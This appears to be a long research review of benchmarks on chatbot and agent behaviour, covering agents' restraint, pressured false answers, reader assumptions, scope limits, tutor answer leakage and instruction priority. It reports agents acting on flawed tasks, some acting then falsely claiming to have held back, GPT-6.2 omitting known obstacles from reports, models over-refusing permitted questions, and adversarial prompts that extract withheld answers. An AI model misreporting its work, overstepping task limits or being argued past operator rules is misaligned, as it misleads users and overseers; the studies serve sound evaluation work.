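Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same score for opposite reasons. Claude was the only one of the 17 models that did better at holding back than at acting, and it failed more of the sound tasks. Across generations, the Claude and Gemini families got better at holding back, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at holding back. The newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-5.5, so the results don't cover GPT-6.2.

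The agents were no more careful when a mistake would change something, refusing 63% of altered tasks that involved changes and 62% of those that asked only for information. Among failures where the problem appeared during the work, 74% occurred after a tool had returned the evidence. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance of the simulated account stopped them.

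Agents held back in 59.1% of runs on average, but the other runs were not all harmful. In 17.8% of runs on altered tasks, the agent didn't take the action but didn't explain that it had stopped, which Liu and colleagues count as a failure. In 19.7% it went ahead without any refusal, and in 2.6% it acted and then claimed to have held back. That last behaviour is rare but especially dangerous, because the user has no reason to look for damage.

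### When the instructions demand an answer

An operator can also cause false certainty by telling a chatbot always to answer. In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar (2026) gave 11 models 133 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable, 33 ambiguous requests, and 125 draft solutions to check for errors. Each model attempted every task three times. In one version, Kumar added an instruction to each task under an otherwise harmless system prompt. For the multiple-choice questions, the instruction was to answer with a letter and not to refuse or "claim insufficient information". For the ambiguous requests, it was not to ask for clarification. For the draft solutions, the added text stated that the draft was correct.

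Eight of the 11 models lost accuracy, from 5.5 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B to 26.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The loss for Gemma 3 27B doesn't meet the stricter statistical threshold that Kumar sets for testing 11 models at once, but the other seven do. Kumar also treats three attempts at the same task as independent, although the attempts often gave similar results, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

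Kumar set out to study threats to shut a model down or replace it, and found that they had almost no effect without the instruction. The accuracy figures combine all three kinds of task, so they don't show that eight models invented answers. The clearest evidence of invention comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro. When it received both the instruction and a threat, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 100% to 15.7%, while its accuracy on answerable ones barely changed. The model could evidently recognise the unanswerable questions under normal conditions.

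Kumar calls this a collapse in the models' ability to recognise what they don't know, but obedience explains it at least as well. The instruction forbade the only response the scoring counted as correct, so a model that followed it was bound to fail. Kumar argues that operators commonly write similar instructions, such as "always provide an answer", but that wording is milder because it lets a model answer that the information is missing. A fairer test of ordinary deployments would use the milder wording and count replies that give a best guess with a warning.

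Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 2.2 points overall under the harmless system prompt, and Kumar credits Anthropic's training for its resistance. The experiment compared finished models from different companies, so it can't show which part of their training made the difference. With a threat and the instruction together, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20.2 points lower on the ambiguous requests. These made up only 11% of the total, so the drop hardly affected its overall score. The study is the work of one independent researcher using his own benchmark, but he has published the data and code for others to check.

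### Leaving out what went wrong

A report can also sound certain because it leaves out a problem the model encountered. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had similar results to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The increase appeared in two tests and involved obstacles that had blocked the models' work, such as a missing file. A user who receives a finished analysis with no mention of the missing file will probably assume that the model read it.

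Failing to report an obstacle differs from estimating confidence poorly, because the model has already met the obstacle and only needs to report it. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, so its omission rate could be different in ordinary use.

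## Assuming who the reader is

What a reply needs to include depends on what its reader already knows. Common ground is the knowledge that people in a conversation share and know they share. Two colleagues who attended the same meeting can talk about "the second option", but they have to describe it to someone who wasn't there. People build common ground as they talk, and they adapt what they say to their listener, though not always well. One common failure is what psychologists call the curse of knowledge, where people who know something find it hard to speak to people who don't.

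Every text assumes something about its reader. Even the reply "At 55" assumes someone who reads English and remembers the question. An instruction to assume nothing about the reader therefore means that the reply shouldn't depend on facts about the reader that nobody has supplied. An assumption is unwarranted if nothing in the instructions or the conversation supports it and the answer would change if it were wrong. It is forbidden if the instructions rule it out, even if it is probably true.

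### What the instructions say about the reader

A system prompt can specify who the reader is, state that the reader is unknown, or not mention the reader at all, and a faithful reply looks different in each case.

If the system prompt describes the reader, the chatbot can write for that person without asking, and should do so throughout the conversation. If a user's messages contradict the description, deciding whether to drop it involves conflicting duties.

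The pension scheme instead told its chatbot to assume nothing about its readers. To follow that instruction, the chatbot has to give an answer that is true for everyone who might plausibly read it, add a condition where it isn't, or ask the user. If the scheme paid pensions from 60, the chatbot could say, "The scheme pays pensions from 60, wherever you live. The tax depends on your country." It can still use details the user volunteers, such as the age and destination in "I'm 26 and moving to Spain."

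If the system prompt doesn't mention the reader, the model has to rely on the conversation and consider how much harm a wrong guess would do. A recipe in grams does little harm to someone who cooks in ounces. An answer about tax can be useless in the wrong country, so the model should ask which country the reader means or state which one the answer applies to. Most available measurements come from cases where the system prompt doesn't mention the reader.

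### Which country the answer belongs to

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 topics, such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. They wrote each topic in English and Chinese and tested it with no system prompt, with one asking for a direct and concise answer, and with one demanding a single answer. An annotator who couldn't see which model had written each reply recorded which country's rules the reply used. A second annotator agreed with the first on 83% of a sample of 150 replies.

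When the system prompt demanded a single answer, 74.5% of replies to the English prompts used American rules, and 53.3% of replies to the Chinese prompts used China's. With no system prompt, the English figure was only about 24%, and about 72% of replies to the English prompts compared several countries or kept to general principles. The Chinese figure was still about 51%. Immigrants and international students often ask about one country's rules in another country's language, so assuming the country from the language can easily mislead them.

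These figures aren't error rates. The prompts were short phrases, which invite something like an encyclopaedia entry, and real users often give more context. The labels also don't distinguish between replies that open with "In the United States" and those that apply American law without mentioning the country.

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers vary by place, such as the emergency phone number, in 12 languages. In languages other than English, 50% of replies contained the American answer. Coincidence would account for 26% of replies, because some countries share the American answer, leaving an excess of 24 percentage points.

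Much of that excess is less serious than it sounds, because in 17.5% of replies the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. Asked in Korean for an international dialling code, one model said that it depended on location and listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. That is close to a faithful reply when the reader's country is unknown. But in 6.5% of replies, the American answer replaced the local one. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gave the date for the American constitution. In another 8.7%, the model gave an American answer that was valid in only some of the countries where the language is spoken. For Spanish speakers, for example, 911 is the right emergency number in Mexico but not in Spain.

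Instruction-tuned versions of open models gave American answers more often than versions that had only been pretrained. The increase closely tracked the number of answers they listed per question. The comparison doesn't separate supervised fine-tuning from preference tuning, so it's unclear which produced the change.

Models have a similar default for currency. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) reports that models gave financial facts in US dollars 80% of the time on average and in the local currency 17% of the time. For distances, the units depended on the country in the question. Models used only metric units for Germany and Japan, but imperial units for 73% of distances between American cities. So a European planning an American road trip could easily get an answer in miles.

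### Age, expertise and reading level

Chatbots usually write for an adult unless something points to a child. For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions that children might ask, such as whether it is okay to lie to make someone happy. They gave each question to 13 models in three forms: with no sign of the user's age, with a hint such as a mention of a school friend, and with a system prompt saying the user was a child aged 7–11. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on how well they suited a child of that age.

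The judge marked 88% of the replies to questions without a hint as unsuited to a child's stage of development. This suggests the models weren't writing for children, but it doesn't show that they were wrong, because nothing in those questions suggested a child. A hint raised the average score by 0.89 points and the system prompt raised it by 1.67, so the models made about half the adjustment when they had to infer the age themselves. Naming the reader in the system prompt worked well in this test, with every model scoring above 3.8 and the best reaching 4.98.

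In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), models explained film recommendations to users with or without technical knowledge. Specifying the user's expertise had less effect on how easy the explanations were to read than adding information about the recommender system. When the prompt left out the user's tastes, models invented a viewing history or a favourite genre for the user.

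An operator can also specify a reading level. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, a standard measure of difficulty, estimates the American school grade that a text suits:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A text with ten words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of about 6 (3.9 + 17.7 − 15.59). *REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models to answer patients' questions at grade 6 without medical jargon. On questions asking for advice, 18 models averaged more than a full grade off the target. Fifteen of these wrote too simply, perhaps partly because of the ban on jargon, and three wrote at too high a level. The averages ranged from grade 2.8 for Qwen2.5-32B to nearly 9.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

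Qiu and colleagues also asked four models to write at grade levels 6, 9, 12 and 15. The models wrote harder text when asked for a higher grade, but they fell further short as the target rose. They were better at raising the difficulty than at reaching the requested grade. All the models in the study are now old, and the formula counts words and syllables, so it doesn't measure whether a patient would understand the answer. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) summarises earlier work with the same result, and adds that moving a text towards a target level often changes its meaning.

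Models may also follow a description of the reader at first and then drift from it. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) told four small open models to tutor beginner, intermediate or advanced learners of Spanish. Each model also played its own student. Across 360 conversations, the tutors wrote the simplest Spanish for beginners and the hardest for advanced learners. But over nine turns, their messages grew longer and harder at every level, and the differences between levels shrank.

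The researchers conclude that a system prompt is too brittle for long conversations. The design allows another explanation. The student's prompt didn't set a level, so a simulated beginner could write fluent Spanish, and the tutor might have adapted to it. Language models tend to copy the style of a conversation. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models continue existing dialogues between people, and the models often matched the previous speaker's style more closely than the original human replies had. Using a student model that kept to beginner's Spanish would show how much of the tutor's drift comes from the system prompt losing its effect.

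### Guesses from small cues

A model can also make assumptions about the reader from details that only fit a stereotype. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, generated 14,000 conversations with three small open models. Simulated users asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, some of which people associate with a particular age, gender, race or social class. Only some users stated their own group at the start.

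The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to detect which group the model associated with the user. In conversations without stereotyped content, the probe classified Gemma 2 9B's state as "Asian" 7.4% of the time. After six rounds on topics stereotypically linked to Asian people, the rate rose to 98.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from zero to 24.6%.

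Users would not have discovered this by asking directly. When they asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. The guess was more likely to appear in responses to other requests. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a story about a festival "from my culture" with Korean street food and K-pop. The story needed some culture, but Llama could have asked the user which one.

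Stating an identity reduced wrong assumptions but didn't always prevent them. When users gave their gender and then raised topics associated with another, Gemma's answers to indirect questions mentioned the other gender 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often. For Llama, the probe detected the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. A probe shows that information is present in a model's internal state, but not that the model uses it, so the change in Gemma's answers is stronger evidence than the probe results. The three models have at most 9 billion parameters each, and larger or newer ones may behave differently.

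### Readers who have not seen the work

Agents can also write as if the reader had seen their work. An agent may search papers, run dozens of analyses and name its own files, while the person who asked for the work sees only the final message. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that person could understand and use such a message. Eight models each worked on four scripted research and business projects and wrote 15 replies per project, 480 in all.

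To judge the replies, the team built a "reader model" that was given only what the requester had: the requests, the requester's own files and the agent's earlier replies. It first listed the questions a requester would need answered to understand the reply, such as which paper "R07" refers to. It then searched the reply and that material for the answers, and had to quote the passage containing each one. A question with no such passage counted as an information gap. A reply failed if it had at least one gap, was in the wrong language or didn't answer the request.

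Of the 480 replies, 258 (54%) failed. The failure rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. Of the failed replies, 222 had information gaps. Many referred to a document or result that the requester had never seen, or used a label that the agent had coined, such as "crn_hierbm25_L". More than half of these labels first appeared in the agent's own files, its saved project notes or the commands it gave its tools. Such labels are avoidable, since none of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed replies contained one. Replies that followed three or more rounds of tool use failed most often, at 70%.

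The reader model is itself a language model, so these rates depend on its judgement. Five people labelled 300 replies as readable or failed, and the reader model matched their majority verdict on 82% of them. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. With 82% agreement, the team's reported κ of 0.60 implies that chance would produce about 55%. The reader model therefore achieved 27 of the 45 percentage points available above chance. Individual annotators agreed with the majority of the other four about as well as the model did, so much of the disagreement reflects real differences over what counts as readable.

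The reader model's verdict on a single reply is still uncertain. Annotators failed 94% of the replies in which it found two or more gaps, but only 71% of those in which it found one. The overall rate looks more reliable. In a separate blind test on 83 replies, annotators failed the agents' ordinary replies 52% of the time. Both checks concern requesters who know the field, and a newcomer would probably find more gaps.

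Telling the agents what the reader knew made little difference. Jiang and colleagues added a notice to the system prompt that the user had seen only the user's own messages and the agent's earlier replies, then had the agents rewrite 256 replies. The failure rate went from 52% to 50%, which could be due to chance. A message listing what the reply must contain, including a definition of every unfamiliar name, lowered it to 43%.

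Models can show the same gap in fiction, knowing what a character can't know but not acting on it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) uses scenes in which a character overhears speech in a language they don't understand and a companion asks about it. Eleven open models playing such characters revealed the content at a rate 66.7 percentage points above a baseline for guessing. Ten of them usually answered correctly when asked separately whether the character could understand the speech, and counting only the scenes where models answered correctly left the rate almost unchanged. But five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake. Speaking as a character also differs from writing to a reader, so the result is only an analogy for the agents' replies.

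### When the description of the reader is wrong

A model can also err by continuing to believe what it was told about the reader despite evidence to the contrary. One researcher tested this in 2026 and posted the results on an online forum. The system prompts described the user as, for example, a child, a novice cook or an expert cardiologist. Another language model played a user who plainly didn't fit the description but never said so.

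The replies showed four patterns. In the first, the model gave no sign of noticing the mismatch. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, was still treating a user as a novice cook after many turns. In the second, the model noticed contrary evidence but kept its view of the user. DeepSeek V4 Pro remarked in its reasoning that a supposed near-beginner in English had written a fairly complex message, then kept using simple words. In the third, the model changed its view but not its replies. DeepSeek V4 Pro recognised that a supposed child was an adult discussing investments and maternity leave, but still explained these topics in terms meant for children. In the fourth, the model noticed the mismatch and adapted. This happened mainly when the mismatch concerned skill, as with the supposed cardiologist, and the user asked for information at a different level. In those cases, the model may have been responding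 to the request without revising its view of the user.

These patterns show what can happen, but not how often. The tests used only 16 scenarios, each run once per set-up, and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed seven of them. Three of the four patterns rely on that model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its replies. The language models that wrote and judged the scenarios were also unreliable. They often included explicit requests for a different level, then counted compliance as adaptation.

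### When the instructions say to assume nothing

There is very little evidence on the instruction the pension scheme gave. Wang and Suresh left out the country, but none of their system prompts stated that it was unknown. Arif and colleagues either specified that the reader was a child or didn't mention age. Neither experiment can show whether a model would comply if told to assume nothing about its readers.

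The nearest test comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*. They added statements such as "I am a senior citizen" to questions whose answers shouldn't depend on identity. One version also included a system-level instruction that discouraged the model from assuming or using any user identity. The researchers measured how unevenly each model performed across 18 identities, by averaging the distance between its score for each identity and its mean score. Zero would mean equal performance for everyone. The table gives this unevenness without the instruction and then with it:

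| Benchmark | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.89 → 0.73 | 1.50 → 1.55 | 0.86 → 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard general knowledge) | 0.35 → 0.37 | 4.48 → 0.61 | 0.52 → 0.49 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.65 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.56 |
| StrongReject (harmful requests) | 0.38 → 0.44 | 0.83 → 1.41 | 0.41 → 0.28 |

The instruction reduced unevenness in 7 of the 12 combinations and increased it in 5. Averaged over the three models, it cut unevenness on MMLU-Pro by 73%, but almost all of that reduction came from gpt-oss-20B. On harmful requests, average unevenness rose by 32%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an instruction can't reliably suppress the influence of identity.

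Even this test differs from the pension scheme's case, because its users had stated who they were. The models had to ignore a known fact about the reader, whereas the pension chatbot had to avoid inventing one. Equal scores also wouldn't rule out a presumed reader, since a model that always wrote for an American adult could score equally for all 18 groups.

Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to give their models a neutral picture of the user by adjusting the models' internal states towards "no information". This also had little success, and answers to indirect questions generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Adjusting the models towards an identity that the user had stated worked much better.

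One possible explanation is that a named reader gives a model someone to write for, while "assume nothing" only tells it what to avoid. The results from Jiang and colleagues fit this explanation, since a list of what to include helped and a notice about the reader didn't. Testing it would require giving models the same questions with and without an instruction that the reader is unknown, then counting how many replies in each group presume a particular reader.

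## Answering when the system prompt says not to

The pension scheme also told its chatbot to answer only questions about the scheme. Researchers have tested limits like this far more often than the instruction to assume nothing about the reader. Two especially useful cases are out-of-scope questions and withheld solutions. An out-of-scope question is harmless, but the system prompt tells the model not to answer it, as when a member asks the pension chatbot for the capital of Australia. A withheld solution is an answer that an operator tells a tutor model to withhold so that the student works it out. Researchers call it answer leakage when the tutor reveals the solution anyway.

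In both cases the content is harmless and the model can usually supply it, so the instruction is the only reason to withhold it. Tests with harmful requests are harder to interpret. A chatbot that won't explain how to make a weapon may be following its system prompt or its safety training, and the refusal looks the same either way. If it does explain, it may have rated the request as less dangerous than the testers did.

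A model might break a harmless limit for any of three reasons. It might interpret the instruction correctly but have a stronger tendency to answer. It might miss the limit, for example by treating "You help members with their pensions" as a description of its job rather than a ban on other subjects. Or it might give the operator's instruction in the system prompt no more weight than the user's message.

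These explanations predict different mistakes. A model that is eager to answer is likely to break rules that hold content back, but not rules that ask for something extra. A model that gives the system prompt low priority is likely to drop any of the prompt's rules when the user asks for the opposite, even a rule about capital letters. If a model fails to recognise limits, spelling them out should help, and the model is likely to sometimes break rules even when the user doesn't want it to. More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

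### Out-of-scope questions

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) turned 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, into 21 single-purpose assistants. One of these, BankHelper, deals with balance enquiries, card activation and general banking questions. Its system prompt lists what it may and may not do, tells it to discard off-topic requests and supplies the sentence it should use to decline. Each assistant received 50 permitted questions and 3,351 out-of-scope ones on exam subjects such as astronomy and world religions. The researchers also tested six closed models, which are available only through their makers' services. These are the English results for ten models:

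| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Plain out-of-scope questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05% | 99.32% |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14% | 99.91% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.32% | 80.42% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62% | 69.73% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.48% | 56.67% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.52% | 25.47% |
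| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% |

Results in the last column range from Qwen-3 235B, which answered fewer than one in a hundred plain out-of-scope questions, to Llama-3.1 8B, which answered about three in four. Size explains only part of this, since Qwen-3 14B refused 98.64% and Llama-3.3 70B, five times as large, refused 69.73%. Mistral 24B's high refusal rate is less impressive because it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it was supposed to answer. The best closed models of 2025 refused almost all plain out-of-scope questions, but the test doesn't cover their successors.

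Most models did far worse when the researchers disguised the same questions as part of the assistant's job. The overall score includes both kinds of question. It is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate A and the refusal rate R, where R is the average of the rates for plain and disguised questions:

score = 2AR / (A + R)

Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.62% of permitted questions (A). It refused 69.73% of plain out-of-scope questions and 4.21% of disguised ones, which average to an R of 36.97%. The score is the harmonic mean of A and R, 2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.93. An ordinary average would give 68.30. The harmonic mean is lower because it stays closer to the smaller number, and it falls to zero for an assistant that answers everything or refuses everything.

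Lei and colleagues conclude that all 20 open-weight models are highly unsafe for single-purpose use, but that verdict depends heavily on the disguised questions. Qwen-3 235B handled permitted and plain out-of-scope questions almost perfectly but scored only 77.77. Mistral 24B refused many permitted questions but scored 79.96 because it also refused more of the disguised ones. If only plain questions counted, Qwen-3 235B would score 99.2, Llama-3.3 70B 82.0 and Llama-3.1 8B 40.6. Those figures would be more useful to an operator whose users are mostly honest.

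The questions also limit what an operator can learn from the test. Bank customers rarely ask multiple-choice questions about astronomy. The researchers checked each question against one randomly chosen assistant before putting it to all 21, so a few may have been within some assistant's scope, though probably not many, since several models refused over 99% of them. More importantly, the questions are far from the assistants' subjects. The pension chatbot's mistake was to discuss the State Pension, which is close to its subject, and a model that declines astronomy questions could easily do the same.

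Some failures occur because the model doesn't recognise the limit. Lei and colleagues repeated their test while adding to the system prompts one part at a time. When the prompt gave only the assistant's role, tasks and permitted behaviour, Llama-3.3 70B refused just 19.62% of plain out-of-scope questions. Adding the list of forbidden behaviour raised this to 32.55%. The next part, which included the rule to discard off-topic requests, raised it to 73.45%, and a ready-made sentence for declining raised it to 84.64%. Phi-4 and Qwen-3 30B also improved most once the prompt stated the limit explicitly. The shortest prompts describe a job without clearly forbidding anything else, so the low refusal rates they produced are hardly disobedience. Operators who write only such a description may wrongly believe they have set a limit.

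Failure to recognise out-of-scope questions can't be the whole explanation, however. As a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B refused 99.60% of plain out-of-scope questions when they opened the conversation, but only 52.99% after it had answered one disguised question. The system prompt and the plain questions were the same in both cases, so the model could evidently recognise that the questions were out of scope. The only difference was that the conversation now contained an example of the assistant ignoring its instructions. Mistral 24B and Gemma-3 27B still refused about 99% of plain out-of-scope questions after the same kind of lapse.

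The effect of step-by-step reasoning also suggests that models can recognise a limit and still break it. Some Qwen-3 models can run with or without written reasoning. Switching it on reduced refusals in all five models of this type, and cut the 32B model's refusals of plain questions from 96.52% to 37.91%. Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a model more likely to justify accepting a question. But in the two sizes where Qwen released a separate reasoning model, that model refused more often than the ordinary one, at 99.52% compared with 81.89% for the 30B models. Reasoning therefore doesn't always make a model less likely to follow a limit, and how the developer trains the model probably matters more.

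Claude 3.5 Haiku, the oddest case, refused only 7.90% of plain questions but 77.96% of disguised ones. The disguised versions told the assistant not to refuse, and the system prompts warn against attempts to override the rules, so the model may have reacted to the manipulation rather than the subject. If so, the system prompt led it to refuse manipulative requests, but it still answered most of the ordinary exam questions that the prompt put off limits.

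None of these results separates eagerness to answer from giving the system prompt too little weight. For every out-of-scope question, the model could give an answer but was instructed not to, so either tendency would lead it to answer.

### Tutors that give the answer away

An instruction to withhold a solution is harder for a tutor to follow than a limit on which subjects it can discuss, because the tutor must keep helping with the problem whose answer it can't reveal. In 2023, Macina and colleagues found that ChatGPT disclosed the solution in 66% of tutoring interactions, according to *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026).

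Zhao and colleagues ran a harder test in April 2026, with simulated students who tried to get the answer out of the tutor. They used 240 school mathematics problems. Each tutor's system prompt contained the problem and its numerical answer, told the tutor to guide the student and repeatedly forbade it to reveal the number. One simulated student was an ordinary model with a prompt to seek the answer. The researchers trained another specifically to keep up the pressure over many messages. A conversation ended when either side stated the correct answer. The table shows how often the tutor was the one to do so:

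| Tutor | Ordinary simulated student | Student trained to press |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | not tested | 4.58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4% | 70% |
| MathDial-SFT | 40% | 70% |
| SocraticLM | 34% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | not tested | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 82% |
| TutorRL-7B | 17% | 83% |

The first column makes some tutors look safer than they are. The ordinary student often solved the problem using the tutor's hints (in 75% of conversations with Qwen2.5-32B, for example), which ended the test before the tutor had much chance to give away the answer. But few real students would press as hard as the trained student. The rate for a typical class could lie anywhere between the two columns.

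Tuning models for tutoring didn't make them leak less often. In the first column, the tutoring models MathDial-SFT, SocraticLM and TutorRL-7B leaked at least as often as general-purpose Qwen models of similar size. Against the trained student, TutorRL-7B lasted 8.65 messages on average, compared with 6.30 for Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was built from, but it leaked just as often in the end. A larger model wasn't always safer either, since Qwen2.5-72B leaked more often than Qwen2.5-32B.

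GPT-5 did much better, disclosing the answer on 11 of the 240 problems (4.58%). But the researchers counted only outright disclosure, and GPT-5 sometimes gave hints that left little to work out. In one conversation it told the student that the answer lay between 9 and 11, which a teacher might reasonably count as leakage too. A language model judged leakage for all the tutors, and it agreed well with human annotators (κ of 0.81), though on only 30 examples.

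How the students asked gives some evidence about why the models leaked. In a set of tests with prewritten messages, Qwen2.5-32B leaked in 46% of conversations overall but in only 6% of those where the student simply demanded the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 40% and 11%. Both models could therefore recognise and obey the limit when the request was blunt. They leaked more often when the student offered a reason for an exception or disguised the request, which suggests that the limit was too easy to argue away or too hard to recognise in disguise. Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 77% of conversations even when students simply demanded the answer. Its prompt named the forbidden number, so it probably didn't fail to recognise the limit, and either eagerness or weak priority could explain the leaks.

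The failure is more gradual on programming problems. As a tutor for these, Qwen2.5-7B leaked a working solution in 88% of conversations with the trained student. It often began with guidance, then outlined the code, wrote separate pieces and finally joined them into a complete program. No sharp line divides a generous hint from a solution, so a tutor can break the rule without any one message clearly doing so. A model that detects a demand for the answer may still fail to detect that it is supplying one.

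Models also give answers away when students ask for shortcuts in a single message. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-72B did so in 37.9% of its replies to chemistry questions, while the most restrained models, Yi-34B and Llama-3.1-70B, did so in 14% to 16%. The study judged replies by what is good for learning, not by whether they obeyed an operator, so these figures are weaker evidence that models break instructions. They also don't show whether students learn more from a tutor that withholds answers, which would take trials with real students.

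### Limits of every kind

When a system prompt puts a question out of scope or tells the model to withhold a solution, the model can obey only by not giving the answer. Broader tests of obedience include rules about format, wording and task, which a model can sometimes follow without giving the user less. These tests can therefore help separate eagerness from the other two explanations.

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a test called RealGuardrails from 14 system prompts that people had written for real assistants. Their 239 handwritten cases include user messages that fit the prompt and others that openly conflict with it, but none that use technical tricks. One assistant writes sales emails and is told not to engage with other topics. A user who can't cancel an Apple TV subscription asks it for a "cold email" to Apple's chief executive. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email, while GPT-4o explained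 that it could help only with sales. This case is closer to the pension chatbot's mistake than a question about astronomy would be, because the request uses sales vocabulary for a purpose outside the assistant's scope.

GPT-4o passed 65.3% of the cases and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, passed 83.3%. Not all the failures are over-answering. About half the cases add a list of banned words to the system prompt, and a model can use one of them by accident while giving the right amount of help.

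Another experiment by Mu and colleagues shows that models break rules even when the user isn't trying to make them. The team added between 1 and 20 rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game, each requiring certain text under a certain condition, and then sent user messages that triggered the rules. All five models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. Eagerness can't explain this, because the rules required extra text, and weak priority can't either, because the user's messages didn't contradict the rules. The models must have lost track of which rule applied. The real system prompts that the team collected contained 5.1 rules on average, so many operators already set more rules than the pension scheme's four.

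*IHEval* comes closer to isolating how models prioritize conflicting instructions. GPT-4o averaged 91.9 points out of 100 when one user message held all the instructions, 91.0 when instructions from different sources agreed and 70.0 when they conflicted. For Llama-3.1 70B, the averages were 92.3, 78.8 and 14.0. In one task, the system prompt told the model to list the verbs in a text and the user asked for a Spanish translation instead. GPT-4o scored 77.2 on listing the verbs, and Llama scored zero.

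A list of verbs and a translation are both complete answers, so eagerness to answer does little to explain why a model would choose the translation. The system prompt was also clear, and Llama scored 89.1 on the same task when nothing contradicted it. The best explanation for its score of zero under conflict is that it gave the system prompt too little priority. The overall averages are harder to interpret because they include conflicts with the output of software tools as well as with users, and because the scoring discourages replies that ask which instruction to follow, which an operator might welcome.

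In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this conflict with rules that a program can check. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. They put one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. Given a single rule, the six models followed it in 75% to 91% of cases. Given both, they followed the system prompt's rule in only 10% to 46% of cases on average. The models seldom mentioned the conflict, with rates from 0.1% for Qwen-7B to 20.3% for Llama-70B.

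These models could prioritize one instruction over another, but putting a rule in the system prompt did little to give it priority. Among replies that obeyed exactly one of the two rules, GPT-4o mini followed the system prompt's rule 47.5% of the time. Geng and colleagues then put both rules in the user's message and attributed one to a large majority of experts and the other to a minority. GPT-4o mini followed the majority's rule 77.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that models learn to defer to authority and consensus during pretraining, but learn the distinction between system and user messages only later, from much less training.

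The same experiment gives slight evidence of a tendency to say more. When neither rule had priority, all six models leaned towards writing at least ten sentences over writing fewer than five, which would make the pension scheme's three-sentence limit harder to keep. But the models disagreed when the rules set word counts. Qwen-7B strongly preferred fewer than 50 words, and Llama-8B more than 300. A general tendency to say more would have pushed both towards the longer answer.

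The models in these three tests are old, and companies have since had time to train for this kind of conflict. Preference tuning can teach a model to hold back. Mu and colleagues used DPO to tune Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of responses in which the preferred one generally followed its instructions more closely. The model's pass rate on the handwritten RealGuardrails cases rose from 47.3% to 72.0%, above GPT-4o's.

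## Does preference tuning cause these behaviours?

Although preference tuning can teach a model to hold back, several research teams suspect that it is what makes chatbots answer too readily in the first place. The argument for that suspicion has five premises:

1. The raters who supply preference data judge a single reply, without seeing how the conversation continues.
2. When raters judge a single reply, they prefer a complete answer to a question.
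3. The reward model learns this preference.
4. Optimisation amplifies it, so a moderate preference among raters becomes a strong habit in the chatbot.
5. The habit persists even when a system prompt forbids it.

The first four would explain why a chatbot over-answers by default. The pension chatbot was instructed to ask, so the fifth is also needed to explain its failure.

### Judging one reply at a time

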